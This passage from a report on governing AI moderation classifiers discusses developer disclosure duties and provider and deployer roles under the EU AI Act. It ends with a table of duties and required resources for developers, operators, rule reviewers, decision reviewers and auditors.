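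The developer still knows things about the model that the forum doesn't. Baseten warns in its card for PolicyLM-1B that editing one clause may not reliably change the model's verdict. A developer that knew of this weakness but didn't disclose it would deserve blame, even if it gave the model away, because writing the warning takes almost no effort.

The AI Act can apply to developers who give their software away. Its definition of a provider, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, includes those who supply a system "free of charge". But the Act exempts most free and open-source systems unless they are high-risk, prohibited or subject to its transparency rules. A forum that builds a moderation system from open weights and puts it into service under its own name is probably both its provider and its deployer.

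An operator that rents a closed model and writes only the policy is still a deployer, even if it never had technical control. Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026) quotes Commission guidelines that define a deployer as whoever takes responsibility for the decision to use a system and for how it is used. Those guidelines concern the Act's transparency rules, but the Act uses the same definition of "deployer" throughout.

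For high-risk systems, the European Union's July 2026 amendments require providers and their suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs. Suppliers of free, open-source tools other than general-purpose models are exempt. If someone else turns a company's system into a high-risk one, another new provision requires the company to tell the new provider about "known limitations and failure modes", unless it had clearly ruled out that use. Neither rule covers ordinary moderation, though the same disclosure requirement would be sensible in any contract for a classifier.

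The forum has no contract and perhaps no engineer. It can't carry out every check that a large platform can, and expecting it to would be unfair, but it can choose a less demanding system. If nobody has time to read the flipped decisions, the forum can turn off automatic edits, or have the classifier flag posts for volunteers without removing them.

### Duties by role

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI shows one way to divide this work. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that model providers must assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. They must also give the people who hold these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power. The code doesn't bind moderation operators, but assigning each duty together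 with the means to perform it, as the code does, would have protected the reviewer in the case above.

A rule reviewer's most important resource is time. At the reading speed assumed earlier, one person can take responsibility for about three edits a day, not forty, when each edit flips 200 decisions. If the operator doesn't provide the items in the last column, the executive who assigned the work should answer for the result.

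| Role | Duties | Needed before anyone holds them responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Test the model on varied policies, dialects and languages; publish known weaknesses; announce updates and what they change | Reports of failures from operators, since the developer may never see the posts |
| Operator's responsible executive | Choose the score, the cost of each kind of error and the limits for each group; pay for enough review; explain the rules and their failures to users | Authority to stop the tuner, and regular error figures for each group |
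| Team that runs the tuner | Attach flipped decisions to every proposal; repeat tests when the model changes; monitor results and reverse bad changes | Labelled posts, access to the old and new models, and permission to halt a release without asking |
| Rule reviewer | Judge the flipped decisions by the public rule; refuse edits that are wrong or impossible to assess; record the reason | Power to refuse any single edit, with nothing released because a deadline passed; both texts and the results by group; about 100 minutes for every 200 flipped decisions; no penalty for refusing |
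| Decision reviewer | Decide each appeal by the public rule; report clauses that keep causing errors | The post's context and the author's explanation; power to reverse the decision; time to read both; a rule reviewer who has to reply |
| Auditor | Sample decisions, plant bad edits and check that refusals take effect | Independence from the tuner's team, and access to the logs, the posts and the people involved |
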